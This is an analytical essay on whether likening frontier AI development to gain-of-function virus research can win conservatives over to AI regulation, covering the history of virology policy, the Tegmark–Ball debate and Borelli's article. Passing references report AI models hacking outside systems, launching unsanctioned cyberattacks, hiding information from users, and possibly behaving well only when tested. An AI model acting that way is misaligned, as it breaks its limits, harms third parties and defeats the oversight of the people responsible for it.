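# Comparing AI development to gain-of-function research to win over conservatives after COVID-19

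## Gain-of-function research and how it became a conservative cause

Gain-of-function research consists of experiments that give an organism a new or stronger trait. In American politics, the phrase nearly always means making a pathogen more transmissible or more lethal. Opposition to that work has become a cause of the American right since COVID-19. Some advocates and commentators now describe developing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) as the same kind of research. They hope that conservatives who want limits on risky virology might come to want limits on AI too. How likely that is depends partly on why conservatives want the virology limits.

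### Bird flu in ferrets

The public argument began in late 2011, with news of two experiments on H5N1 bird flu. H5N1 has killed around half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passes between people. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, tried to learn which changes would let it spread. They altered the virus and gave it to ferrets, which catch and pass on flu much as people do. Each team produced a version that spread between ferrets through the air.

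The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, paid for the work, which its officials saw as preparation for a pandemic. Other scientists worried that the papers could serve as instructions for bioterrorists. A federal advisory board on biosecurity first recommended publishing them with some details cut. That compromise fell through, according to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work*, and in early 2012 officials called the board to Bethesda, Maryland, to choose between publishing the papers in full and not publishing them at all. Anthony Fauci, whose NIH institute had funded the research, argued for publication, and the board voted to publish both papers.

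Virologists use "gain of function" for a much wider range of work than this, much of it low-risk. Adapting a flu strain to grow well in chicken eggs, as vaccine makers do, also gives the virus a new function. Experiments like the ferret studies are rare. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who sat on the board, told Undark that perhaps a dozen laboratories in the world do them, including a handful in the United States. Some experts therefore prefer a label such as "gain-of-function research of concern" for the risky part. The most famous dispute over gain-of-function research depends on this distinction.

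### A dispute among scientists

For most of the 2010s, the people trying to restrict this research were other scientists. In a paper he co-wrote in 2014, the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch used data on how often laboratory workers catch the germs they handle to argue that each such study carried a small but real chance of starting a pandemic. He also argued that safer methods could supply the same information. Kawaoka disagreed, saying that his experiments had already shown that countries should stockpile bird flu vaccine and that the alternatives were not good enough.

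Then, over one summer, government laboratories had several safety lapses. Dozens of employees at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to anthrax, someone found six vials of smallpox virus in an unsecured storeroom on the NIH campus, and the CDC accidentally shipped out a dangerous flu virus. Lipsitch helped gather about twenty people, most of them academics, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where they called for a proper weighing of risks and benefits. Hundreds of scientists signed their statement, and hundreds signed a rival one that expressed confidence in existing safety standards. One of the critics, the Columbia microbiologist Dickson Despommier, wondered on a podcast whether the Cambridge organizers were "a reactionary rightist group". They weren't, and a few months later the Obama administration paused new federal funding for gain-of-function studies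 on influenza and certain coronaviruses.

The government lifted the pause in 2017 and replaced it with case-by-case review. An anonymous committee in the Department of Health and Human Services examined proposals that might produce a more dangerous pandemic pathogen, and the NIH could fund those the committee approved. This arrangement satisfied neither the researchers nor their critics. One team told Undark that it applied for money in February 2022 to study mutations in a weakened coronavirus, spent hundreds of hours on the committee's paperwork, and was rejected in July 2024, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful. For critics of the research, the committee worked in private and sat in the same department as the main funder.

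The pause and the review framework applied only to federally funded research. A company that paid for its own experiments fell outside them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The main program that does cover privately funded work is the Federal Select Agent Program, which legally controls who may hold, use and transfer listed germs and toxins.

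### COVID-19 and the partisan turn

The Wuhan Institute of Virology, which had used NIH money to study coronaviruses, is a few miles from the market linked to many of the first known COVID-19 patients. Fauci's institute made a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, which passed part of it on to the Wuhan institute. *Fauci Summoned*, a newsletter piece by James Lyons-Weiler that is hostile to Fauci, cites a later federal audit of about $8 million in NIH awards to EcoHealth, of which about $1.8 million went to eight other recipients, including the Wuhan institute. The auditors faulted both the NIH and EcoHealth. One progress report was nearly two years late, and EcoHealth should have told the NIH at once about an experiment in which an altered virus grew past an agreed limit. These findings don't link the grants to the pandemic. The NIH has said that the viruses studied with American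 funding differed from the one that causes COVID-19, as HealthDay notes in *Scientists Defend Fauci's Pandemic Work As Senate Hearing Turns Bitter* (2026).

In May 2021 Fauci told Rand Paul, a Republican senator from Kentucky, that the NIH "has not ever and does not now fund" gain-of-function research at the Wuhan institute. Paul challenged him again in July, describing experiments in which altered bat coronaviruses had acquired new properties. Fauci would not retract his statement. "If anybody is lying here, Senator, it is you," he said. Fauci held that the work did not meet the government's regulatory definition of gain-of-function research, while Paul held that a virus that gains an ability has gained a function, whatever the regulations call it. Because they used the term differently, each could sincerely think the other was lying.

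Scientists' statements in 2020 made this worse. Early in the pandemic, Fauci and Francis Collins, then the NIH director, took part in private discussions that acknowledged the virus might have reached people through a laboratory accident rather than from an animal. The public learned of these discussions more than a year later, through a lawsuit over government records. In the meantime, prominent scientists had published letters condemning this lab-leak hypothesis. Laura Kahn, a former Princeton biosecurity scholar, told Undark that virologists had made it taboo. By 2021, the appearance of a cover-up had turned an old argument about laboratory safety into a partisan one.

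Gain-of-function research became a conservative cause amid much broader anger over the pandemic response. Conservatives blamed Fauci for lockdowns, mask guidance and the promotion of vaccines, and he became the main target of their resentment. Someone who calls gain-of-function research an outrage in 2026 may therefore be objecting to the research itself, such as virus experiments on ferrets, or to pandemic policies such as school closures.

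Republicans continued to raise the subject in Congress. In August 2022 a subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security committee held a hearing on gain-of-function research, with Paul as its leading Republican. The Federalist, a conservative magazine, reported that only Republicans took part, while the official record lists a Democrat as present. Both accounts can be right, since a senator may attend a hearing without questioning anyone, but either way Republicans showed more interest than Democrats.

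By 2026 Paul chaired the full committee, and he subpoenaed Fauci, who was 85 and had retired in 2022. At the July 29 hearing, Fauci invoked his Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination and refused to answer more than 100 questions, as Reuters reported in *Fauci invokes Fifth Amendment at Rand Paul-led US Senate COVID hearing* (2026). He even refused to tell Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, what day it was. President Biden had pardoned Fauci in January 2025 for his earlier conduct, but the pardon does not cover new testimony, and Fauci accused Paul of staging the hearing to trap him. In the days before the hearing, Paul had published 1,141 pages of Fauci's pandemic diary, which he presented as proof of deception. Fauci's side replied that the entries matched his public statements at the time.

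On August 6 the committee voted along party lines to hold Fauci in contempt of Congress. Paul said the vote concerned only Fauci's refusal to testify, while Gary Peters of Michigan, the committee's senior Democrat, warned that it would give future witnesses a reason to resist questioning, according to Texas Public Radio's *Senate Homeland Security committee votes to hold Fauci in contempt of Congress* (2026). The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. Three weeks after the vote, Raw Story's *Trump officials secretly stall Fauci prosecution over fatal flaw* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Trump administration officials who had doubts about the case were holding it up.

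Nobody has settled where the virus came from. The FBI said in 2023 that a laboratory leak was the likely cause, and the CIA reached the same view in January 2025 with "low confidence". Four other intelligence agencies and the National Intelligence Council think natural transmission from an animal is more likely. A World Health Organization advisory group concluded in 2025, after three years of work, that the weight of the available evidence favours an animal source, and many virologists who study the question agree. A 2024 study in the journal *Cell* found that positive samples from the Wuhan market clustered around a stall that sold live animals. Supporters of the lab-leak hypothesis correctly reply that these analyses rest on incomplete data from the Chinese government and that no one has found an infected animal from the market, but neither point is evidence of a leak.

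### From review to prohibition

In May 2024, the Biden administration merged two sets of oversight rules, one for research that could be misused and one for research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. Like the earlier rules, the new policy applied to institutions that take federal money. It was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but on May 5 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), which ordered a replacement.

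The order created a category called "dangerous gain-of-function research" for experiments that make a disease-causing agent more harmful or more transmissible in a way that could have significant consequences for society. It listed seven outcomes that count, including defeating a vaccine, resisting treatment, changing which species the agent can infect and bringing back an extinct agent. Federal funding for such work was to end immediately in China and other "countries of concern", and in any country with inadequate oversight. Inside the United States, agencies were to suspend funding for it until the new policy was ready.

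Trump's order also addressed private laboratories. It gave the White House science office 180 days to produce a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" dangerous research done without federal money, and to propose legislation if the government lacked the authority to do this. The Congressional Research Service noted that earlier policies had not covered this research. In *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, placed Trump in a long bipartisan tradition of guarding against biological catastrophe, but warned that the order also threatened research the country needs to prepare for pandemics.

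The replacement policy was due within 120 days and took more than fourteen months. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated July 20, and officials released it on July 28, the day before Fauci's hearing. NIH's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research in the agency's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

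Agencies may no longer fund such research anywhere, and the definition now covers more experiments. Under the 2025 order, an experiment had to "seek or achieve" one of the seven outcomes, but a "substantial risk" of achieving one is now enough. Agencies may still fund a second tier, "potential" dangerous research, after an independent panel has checked that it will not fall under the ban. Scientists must state in writing which tier their proposal falls into. If funded work unexpectedly turns dangerous, they must stop and notify the government within 24 hours. Scientists or institutions that fail to report can lose up to five years of federal life-science funding. Purely computational research is exempt from the ban unless it involves a foreign entity of concern.

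The toughest rules the critics have won are mostly conditions on grants, so they leave most privately funded work alone. An institution that takes any federal life-science funding must also report dangerous experiments funded by others. An institution that takes none is only strongly encouraged to adopt similar procedures, with a hint that ignoring this might hurt later applications for federal money. The drafters concede in a footnote that stopping the research at every US institution would require a new law, and they leave the question of private funding to a working group. The United States still had no overarching biosafety law in mid-November, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026).

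Infectious disease experts have a different objection to the policy. They fear it will leave the country less prepared for the next outbreak, as Infection Control Today reports in *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026).

### The Risky Research Review Act

Paul's remedy is the Risky Research Review Act, on which he has partnered with Peters, the Democrat who fought the contempt vote. The bill would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board, an independent federal agency whose approval other agencies would need before funding high-risk life-science research. The summary at GovInfo (2025), the government's publications site, defines that research as work that could be misapplied to threaten the public seriously, or that could make certain high-risk pathogens, such as Ebola, more transmissible or virulent. The board would weigh benefits against risks and set minimum safety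 controls, and it could reopen awards made before the law passed. In the 2024 version, which EIN Presswire's *S. 4667, Risky Research Review Act* summarizes, the president would appoint the members, the Senate would confirm them, and they would have 120 days to decide on a proposal.

The July 2026 policy has a review panel too, but a weaker one. The funding agencies set it up, and it makes recommendations to them. Paul's board would be independent of the agencies and could say no, and a later president could not abolish it alone. Like the policy, the bill would not cover private research.

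The bill has had support from both parties. After Paul and Peters negotiated the text, the Homeland Security committee approved it 8 to 1 in September 2024, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) in *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research Review Act*. Paul reintroduced it in March 2025, and the committee approved it again in July by 11 to 2, with the Democrats Ruben Gallego and Andy Kim opposed, according to AAMC's *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills*. The contempt vote, by contrast, split along party lines, so Democrats on the committee seem willing to back an outside check on laboratories but not the pursuit of Fauci.

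The bill went onto the Senate calendar on September 17, 2025. It was still there in August 2026, according to the bill tracker Modern Action, and no news of a floor vote had followed by December. The bill will die unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. In principle, the Senate could still pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the recorded vote unless a senator objects. Larry Goldberg reports in *Senate Passes Ali Revival Act by Unanimous Consent*, an article for a boxing news site, that the Senate passed a boxing bill this way after the November election, in which Democrats won both chambers. But Gallego and Kim have voted against Paul's bill, and either of them could block it by objecting.

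### Four grievances

Opponents of gain-of-function research tend to voice four complaints in one breath. They are separable, and a person can hold one without the others.

The oldest argument against gain-of-function research is the risk of an accident, and it does not depend on the lab-leak hypothesis being true. Lipsitch was making it in 2014, based on infection rates among laboratory workers. COVID-19, which killed more than 1.1 million Americans, may be an example of such an accident. The standard reply is that naturally evolving viruses are more dangerous. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, told Undark that policymakers were fretting over research far less threatening than the viruses evolving all around us.

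A second complaint is about public money. Trump's order accuses the Biden administration of approving federal life-science funding in China, and much of the anger over Wuhan is about American taxpayers having helped pay for the laboratory's work. This complaint is easy to address, since a government can stop funding research without passing a law. But someone who objects only to the funding has no reason to object when a company takes the same risk with its own money.

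Another objection was to self-regulation by experts. When the 2024 bill advanced, Jay Bhattacharya, a Stanford health economist who became NIH director the next year, said that scientists would no longer have "carte blanche to regulate themselves" and that the people who pay for the work should have a voice in the risks. Biosafety Now collected his statement with similar ones in *Historic Biosafety Law Advances with Strong Bipartisan Support!* This objection is about who decides, so it would apply even to a laboratory with a spotless safety record. An outside board with a veto addresses it more directly than a funding ban does.

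Fauci's critics complain most about concealment, and some of their complaints have held up in court. David Morens, a senior adviser to Fauci, pleaded guilty in August 2026 to conspiring to hide COVID-era records from public-records requests, according to Justin Hart's *Fauci's "Murder Session"*, a partisan newsletter that quotes the plea papers. Morens admitted moving his exchanges with EcoHealth's president to a private email account. Prosecutors have not charged Fauci. Rules about pathogens would do little for people whose main grievance is hidden records. They want subpoenas and prosecutions, which Paul's committee spent the summer of 2026 pursuing.

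## The comparison with AI as its users have made it

### An early question on a forum

People who worry about AI discussed the comparison among themselves before anyone aimed it at conservatives. In *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?*, a post from around 2022 on the forum LessWrong, a writer who admits to being fairly confused asks whether some AI research deserves the suspicion that people feel toward experiments on viruses. The writer uses "capabilities" for things people want an AI system to do, such as recognizing a cat in a picture or curing cancer, and "gain of function" for abilities that "no sane person" would want it to have. An example of a gain of function is a system knowing whether it is out in the real world, which could let it behave well only during tests.

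The writer concedes that the boundary between the two groups is unclear. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable ones, could belong to either, depending on how seriously you take the risks of AI.

The post also describes a dilemma for AI safety researchers. They would want to detect when an AI system was acquiring abilities that would let it take power from humans, but to test the detector, they would have to build some of those abilities themselves. Fouchier and Kawaoka gave much the same reason for their ferret experiments.

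One person replied that people in this dispute use the biological term only for a few dangerous functions, not for bacteria that make insulin. The equivalent for AI would be to pick out the dangerous functions. For example, the reply says nobody should train Gato, a general-purpose system from DeepMind, to find unknown security holes in software. Another reply said that "All technological development is gain-of-function research on matter," so the important question is how dangerous the new function is.

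Critics of virology insist on the same point. In *Headwinds and harm*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who writes weekly essays for the campaign group Biosafety Now, argues that their dispute was only ever about the dangerous kind of research. So anyone who calls AI development "gain-of-function research" still has to say which ability is dangerous and why.

### Tegmark's argument from liability

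Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, has tried to win over conservatives by comparing AI development to gain-of-function research. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Late that year, on Liron Shapira's podcast, Tegmark defended the proposed ban against Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The transcript is in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*.

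Ball first argued that a company should be free to release a new technology as long as it isn't reckless or grossly negligent. If the technology hurts people, they can sue. Tegmark asked whom the company would pay if everyone was extinct. Ball then imagined someone using an AI model to start a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage. A lawsuit would bankrupt OpenAI and still leave most of the damage uncompensated, so he agreed that for risks of this size it makes sense to have policies that don't depend on a lawsuit.

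Tegmark then turned to COVID-19. Suppose, he said, there is some probability that Peter Daszak, the president of EcoHealth Alliance, and his collaborators created the virus. Suing Daszak would be pointless because he couldn't pay for the damage. Tegmark said governments therefore restrict such experiments beforehand, requiring special laboratories and approvals. AI companies, he said, talk excitedly about building automated AI researchers. He called building them "digital gain-of-function research" and said it made no sense to have binding rules only for the biological kind.

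The argument is better than it might look, because it requires only that the lab-leak hypothesis might have been true, and Ball had already granted the premise about liability.

But Tegmark made the precedent sound stronger than it is. The bans on dangerous gain-of-function research are mostly conditions on federal grants, and if Congress copied those for AI, a company that took no federal money could carry on as before. Tegmark wants AI companies to prove their systems safe to an independent regulator before release, so he is asking for more than the United States has imposed on most private virology. (He was also loose with a number. He said that the bird flu strain studied in Wisconsin kills 95% of humans, when the figure for known cases of H5N1 is around half.)

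It's also unclear how closely recursive self-improvement resembles an experiment on a virus. The ferret researchers sought one specific trait, but an AI system that improves AI systems might produce many new abilities that nobody had planned. Ball objected that every general-purpose technology is used to improve itself. People use iron to make better iron and computers to make better computers, he said, and this has never run out of control. Tegmark answered that people had always been part of those loops and had set their pace, whereas in a nuclear explosion each splitting atom causes more to split without anyone's involvement.

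Tegmark seems right that the history of loops with people in them is little guide to loops without people. But neither his point nor the virus comparison establishes that AI research will soon run without people, or that disaster would follow if it did. The comparison shows how a society might treat a danger of this size, if the danger is real.

### Where to draw the line

AI and gain-of-function research also differ in their benefits. Wain-Hobson challenges defenders of dangerous gain-of-function research to name one drug, vaccine or diagnostic test that came out of it. The same challenge would make little sense for the AI industry. The abilities that make an AI system dangerous may also make it useful. Ball expects AI systems to solve famous problems in mathematics and compress decades of science into years.

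Tegmark is happy for companies to race ahead with what he calls controllable tools, such as self-driving cars and AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He wants to hold back only superintelligence. American policy on virology is roughly similar. It prohibits a narrow class of research but lets most of the field continue.

Ball doubts that anyone could write this line into law. He imagined a future model, "GPT-7", that is better than any human at coding and legal reasoning and also speeds up AI research. He sees nothing inherently dangerous in it, yet a law that defined superintelligence by such abilities would ban it. Tegmark replied that the law needn't define superintelligence. It could list outcomes that society won't accept, such as the overthrow of the US government or terrorists being taught about bioweapons, and leave companies to show that their systems won't cause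 them. President Trump's 2025 order on virology similarly lists seven outcomes.

Ball's rejoinder is good. Aviation regulators check specific claims about specific parts, such as the chemistry of a turbine blade, rather than asking a manufacturer to prove that a plane will never crash. But it is unclear what specific claims a company could make about a system that can attempt almost anything. A virologist at least knows which virus is in the dish and which trait the experiment is meant to change.

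He also worries about how a regulator would use its power. He wouldn't fear a panel that voted only on whether a model was likely to take over the world, but he expects the panel to weigh job losses and other harms too, and to block a good model because it threatens someone's livelihood. This is less of a risk with a board that reviews virus experiments, since hardly anyone's job depends on stopping them.

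### Ball's physical chokepoints

Ball thought AI was already relevant to gain-of-function research in the literal sense. He pointed to the Arc Institute in California, where scientists train models on genetic sequences instead of text, and said that such models can simulate the evolution of more virulent viruses. Researchers at Arc and Stanford have used this approach to design viruses that infect bacteria, and Common Dreams reports that they urged others doing similar work to consult safety and security professionals.

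Ball would rather the government act where the danger has to become physical than regulate the models. The models are "bits", he said, which are very hard to regulate. Governments don't control computers or software in general, even though people have used both to kill. High-containment laboratories are one place to act. Companies that make DNA to order are another, because the government can require them to check whether a customer is trying to build a pathogen. Ball had worked on these policies in the White House.

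This alternative looks sensible for engineered pandemics, but much of it was still missing well after the debate. In February 2026, when Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a biosecurity bill, Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026) wrote in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* that the country still lacked clear, accountable oversight of biological risks. In June the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft AI signed an open letter urging the government to screen sales of synthetic material that could be used in bioweapons. Fortune (2026) reported that one of the letter's two organizers was the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative-leaning think tank where Ball is a senior fellow. Ball himself had described these standards as still emerging and said that AI made them more urgent.

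The larger problem is that DNA screening stops only people or machines that need to order DNA. It would not stop an AI agent from breaking into a company's computers. Ball said catastrophic cyberattacks could also be handled without regulating models, but the chokepoints he went on to name were biological. Tegmark mainly feared losing control of AI altogether, and screening DNA orders would block only one of the ways such an AI could cause harm.

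Frontier AI also has physical chokepoints, because developers train it in enormous data centers full of specialized chips. Someone could therefore accept Ball's principle that governments should regulate matter and not bits, and still favor limits on AI development.

The dispute stems from a disagreement about the odds. Ball put the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people at about 0.01%. Tegmark thought that without regulation the chance of losing control was over 90%. Ball expected general safety standards for AI to develop over a decade or more, and when Tegmark asked whether this might be after superintelligence, Ball said maybe, yes. People who share Ball's estimate will find the comparison with bird flu overwrought, however carefully someone explains it.

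Ball is close to the kind of person the comparison is supposed to win over, since he worked for Trump and supports controls on dangerous biology, but it didn't persuade him. That is weak evidence about anybody else, because he already had a worked-out position on AI and most voters don't.

### Borelli's appeal to conservatives

Tegmark wasn't speaking to conservatives in particular, and he spent far longer on comparisons with drug approval than with viruses. Joe Borelli, a consultant and former minority leader of the New York City Council, built a whole article on the virus comparison. *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures*, published in the conservative Washington Examiner on August 30, 2026, is the clearest known attempt to use the gain-of-function frame on a conservative audience.

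Borelli begins by telling readers that he isn't a science guy and that they probably aren't either, which puts him and them on one side and the "expert class" on the other. He writes that Fauci loved dangerous experiments the way a teenager loves dropping a firework down a manhole, just to see what would happen. AI developers seem to him to be pushing the limits of their technology with as little restraint. Americans are now asking why their government allowed and funded gain-of-function research without adequate safeguards, and he thinks they should ask the same questions about AI.

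Then he says that AI has already had its own "lab leaks". His examples are OpenAI models that hacked into Hugging Face, an online platform for machine learning, and unsanctioned cyberattacks by Anthropic's Mythos 5. He admits that he is simplifying, but argues that the systems did things they weren't supposed to do, and that this will get worse as they become more capable and AI research becomes automated.

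Trump is the hero of Borelli's story. Borelli concedes that no Republican likes to lead on regulation, but says the president was "willing to step in" on virology and could do so again.

Having compared AI to gain-of-function research, Borelli refuses to treat it the same way. A ban on the virology model would be an "extreme approach" that the country should avoid "under any circumstance". He asks for these measures instead:

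- AI companies would have to report harmful incidents, so that the public need not rely on their goodwill.
- The president's existing order on cyber threats from AI would extend to systems that companies use only internally.
- The government might eventually need a way to "pace" development, which he describes as speed limits and brakes.
- Trump would begin talks with China's president, Xi Jinping, on an agreement that paces both countries, much as Reagan dealt with the Soviets.

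The incident reports have a precedent in the virology rules, which set a 24-hour deadline for notifying the government. Pacing has no such precedent, since no one has proposed limiting how fast virologists work. So Borelli uses the comparison to alarm readers in the first half of the article, then drops most of it when he gets to policy.

This may be shrewd politics, since a reader can share his anger at Fauci without accepting a ban on AI. But if the two kinds of research are as alike as he says, why should one be banned and the other only given speed limits? He could reasonably answer that AI has far greater benefits, but that would weaken the comparison.

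The parallel also has problems. Borelli ends by suggesting that COVID-19 might not be the world's standard for technological disasters if Fauci and his colleagues had shown more humility a decade ago. This treats the lab-leak hypothesis as settled, when it is still disputed. In November 2026 the NIH's director asked the journal *Nature* to investigate who really wrote an influential 2020 paper favoring a natural origin. The Los Angeles Times column *Trump administration renews its attack on Anthony Fauci with a discredited claim* (2026) responded that no scientific evidence for a leak had ever emerged. Readers who agree with the column will reject Borelli's article because of its premise. Tegmark asked readers to accept much less, since he spoke only of "some probability".

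The AI incidents, by contrast, did happen, so Borelli's "lab leaks" are better established than the leak he compares them to. They also did far less harm, and a company can shut down a misbehaving agent, while nobody can recall a virus once it spreads. Future incidents may be more harmful and harder to stop, which would make them much more like a leak. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

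Fauci is an awkward match for AI developers because he was an official who funded other people's experiments with public money and defended that research. Borelli's best evidence comes from AI developers. He cites a statement, signed by 1,370 employees of leading AI companies, that the technology might advance beyond anyone's ability to control it. He tells readers to listen to these programmers a few paragraphs after telling them to distrust experts.

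His hopes for Trump soon suffered a setback. On September 14, about two weeks after the article, Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026).

### Which grievances carry over

Borelli moves freely between the different complaints that conservatives have about virology. Some of them fit AI much better than others.

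| Grievance | Against virologists | Against AI developers | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of an accident | An altered virus could escape; nobody has settled whether one did in Wuhan | AI agents have broken into outside systems | Yes, with clearer evidence of accidents but much less harm so far |
| Public money | NIH grants helped pay for coronavirus research in Wuhan | Private investors and customers pay for most frontier AI | Mostly no |
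| Self-regulation by experts | Scientists and the agencies that funded them judged the risks | Companies largely judge the risks of their own products | Yes, almost unchanged |
| Concealment | A Fauci adviser admitted conspiring to hide records | Companies have disclosed some incidents, mostly by choice | Partly |

The comparison is weakest on funding, because taxpayers don't pay for most AI development. Tegmark makes a similar-sounding complaint when he says that leaving superintelligence unregulated would be "spectacular corporate welfare", but he means that the industry is exempt from the kind of rules others face, and taxpayers don't pay for that exemption.

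The comparison fits best on self-regulation, because that concern doesn't depend on where COVID-19 came from or who pays for the work. The concern may apply more strongly to AI, since a company that judges its own product also profits from selling it. Tegmark makes this point when he asks for independent experts "who don't have money on the line".

The comparison fits less well on concealment. Part of the anger about COVID-19 is directed at the Chinese government. *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, in The New Atlantis, describes that government's response to questions about the Wuhan laboratory as uncooperative and duplicitous. No one has shown that American AI companies have done anything comparable, and OpenAI itself disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Borelli writes about AI models that conceal information from their users, but that is a different grievance from deception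 by officials. He demands compulsory reports because of a more modest worry, that a company which discloses its accidents voluntarily could stop doing so.

The table leaves out the anger at Fauci over pandemic policy because that anger was never about research. A writer can mention Fauci and hope that readers will direct some of it at AI, but nothing in AI development corresponds to the policies that caused it, such as school closures.

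### How common the comparison is

The comparison is rare. Nine searches of news and web pages up to December 2026 found no officeholder or broadcaster who had used it. Besides the forum post, Tegmark and Borelli, they found only two newsletter writers, neither of whom was trying to win conservatives over to AI regulation. The searches didn't cover podcasts or X systematically, so they probably missed some uses.

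Mark Honigsbaum, who writes about epidemics, says in *Regulate or die!* (2026) that warnings about superintelligent AI "echo" the old concerns about gain-of-function experiments, and then asks whether the prophecies of doom are overblown. His question shows how the comparison could backfire, since people who think the virology scare was exaggerated may decide that the AI scare is too.

The other, the virologist Angela Rasmussen, turns the accusation on AI companies, which she criticizes for worrying about dangerous biology while their own systems escape. Rasmussen (2026) writes in *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons* that virology is already regulated at the institutional, local and federal levels, and that virologists aren't allowed to take catastrophic risks. She overstates how tight the rules are, at least for private laboratories. Still, she and Tegmark agree that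 AI developers work under looser rules than virologists do, and she reaches that conclusion while defending the people Borelli attacks.

Articles that mention both AI and gain-of-function research usually connect them through the risk that AI could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. That worry is behind the CEOs' letter to Congress, and it comes up in Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026), where a biosecurity entrepreneur says he most fears an accidental release from a deliberate weapons program. The federal virology policy of July 2026 also covers AI only in this sense, applying when scientists plan to make a dangerous agent that came out of computational research, as the Congressional Research Service explains. None of these sources treats building AI as gain-of-function research.

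Conservatives who already want limits on AI mostly use other comparisons. In May 2026 a coalition led by the group Humans First asked Trump to require safety tests for frontier models before release, and argued that companies can't be trusted to police themselves. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* reports that the signatories compared AI with nuclear material and aircraft certification, and reports no mention of virology. One signatory, Jason Van Beek, works for Tegmark's own institute. Another, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, prefers religious language. "We are summoning the demon," he said of AI in an interview for Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* (2026).

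Wain-Hobson has nearly reversed the comparison, though critics of virology might seem the people most likely to adopt it. He still sees virologists as the reckless experts, and he sees an AI company as helping to catch them. In September 2026 Anthropic published examples of people misusing its systems, including several cases of work on viruses. Kristian Andersen, who co-wrote the 2020 paper on COVID-19's origin, called one of the examples basic research and worried that companies like Anthropic could decide which research is too dangerous and shut it down. In *Anthropic Park 2*, Wain-Hobson was delighted that "for once" a company with something at stake was pointing out problem cases, and asked whether Andersen would rather let the academics decide.

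## What experiments on framing say the comparison could do

No known experiment has tested the gain-of-function frame on conservatives or anyone else. Experiments on other metaphors, other moral arguments and other warnings about AI give a rough idea of what to expect.

The comparison could change minds in three ways. The first is analogy, where people apply their judgment of one case to another. Someone who thinks virologists shouldn't be trusted to police themselves may decide that AI companies shouldn't be either. The second is moral reframing, which means arguing for a policy in terms of values the audience already holds. The third is a party cue, a sign of which side a person's party takes. A Republican who hears that AI developers are the new Fauci may conclude, without thinking about viruses, that his party opposes them.

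Borelli's article uses all three at once, but their expected effects differ. If the comparison persuades by analogy, it should work on anyone who dislikes risky virology, including Democrats, and it shouldn't need Fauci's name. If it persuades through the party cue, the name matters most, and Democrats' views may well shift in the opposite direction.

### Analogy

The best-known experiment on metaphor and policy involves a virus. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave people a short passage about rising crime in an invented city called Addison, then asked what the city should do. Some read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and others that it was a virus infecting it. About 75% of the beast group proposed enforcement, such as more police, compared with about 56% of the virus group, who were more inclined to look for causes and reform society. This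 difference was larger than the one between Democrats and Republicans. People didn't notice the metaphor's influence, and explained their answers by pointing to the crime statistics in the passage.

The effect remained when the researchers reduced the metaphor to a single word. In a later series of experiments, described in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013) had people choose from a list of solutions instead of proposing their own, and again reported an effect.

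A swing of nearly 20 points would be unusually large for a metaphor, and other researchers doubted it. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014) reports four follow-up experiments that found the metaphor had no effect. Reading the passage seemed to change people's preferences whichever version they got. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) with two more experiments and three tasks that measured how people currently thought about crime. They argued that opinion on crime had shifted since the original work and that the metaphors still influenced people.

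That reply came from the people whose finding was in dispute, so it doesn't settle much, but they have some wider support. *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs concepts*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others), found that metaphors shifted political beliefs and attitudes compared with literal wording. The shift was larger when a message relied on a metaphorical concept and not just on metaphorical words. If that pattern holds here, Tegmark's passing phrase "digital gain-of-function research" should shift views less than Borelli's article, which builds its whole case around the comparison.

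Even if the original result is right, it doesn't apply directly to AI. Everyone who read about Addison could see that crime was a problem, and the metaphor only steered them toward one remedy or another. Borelli first has to persuade readers that there is a problem.

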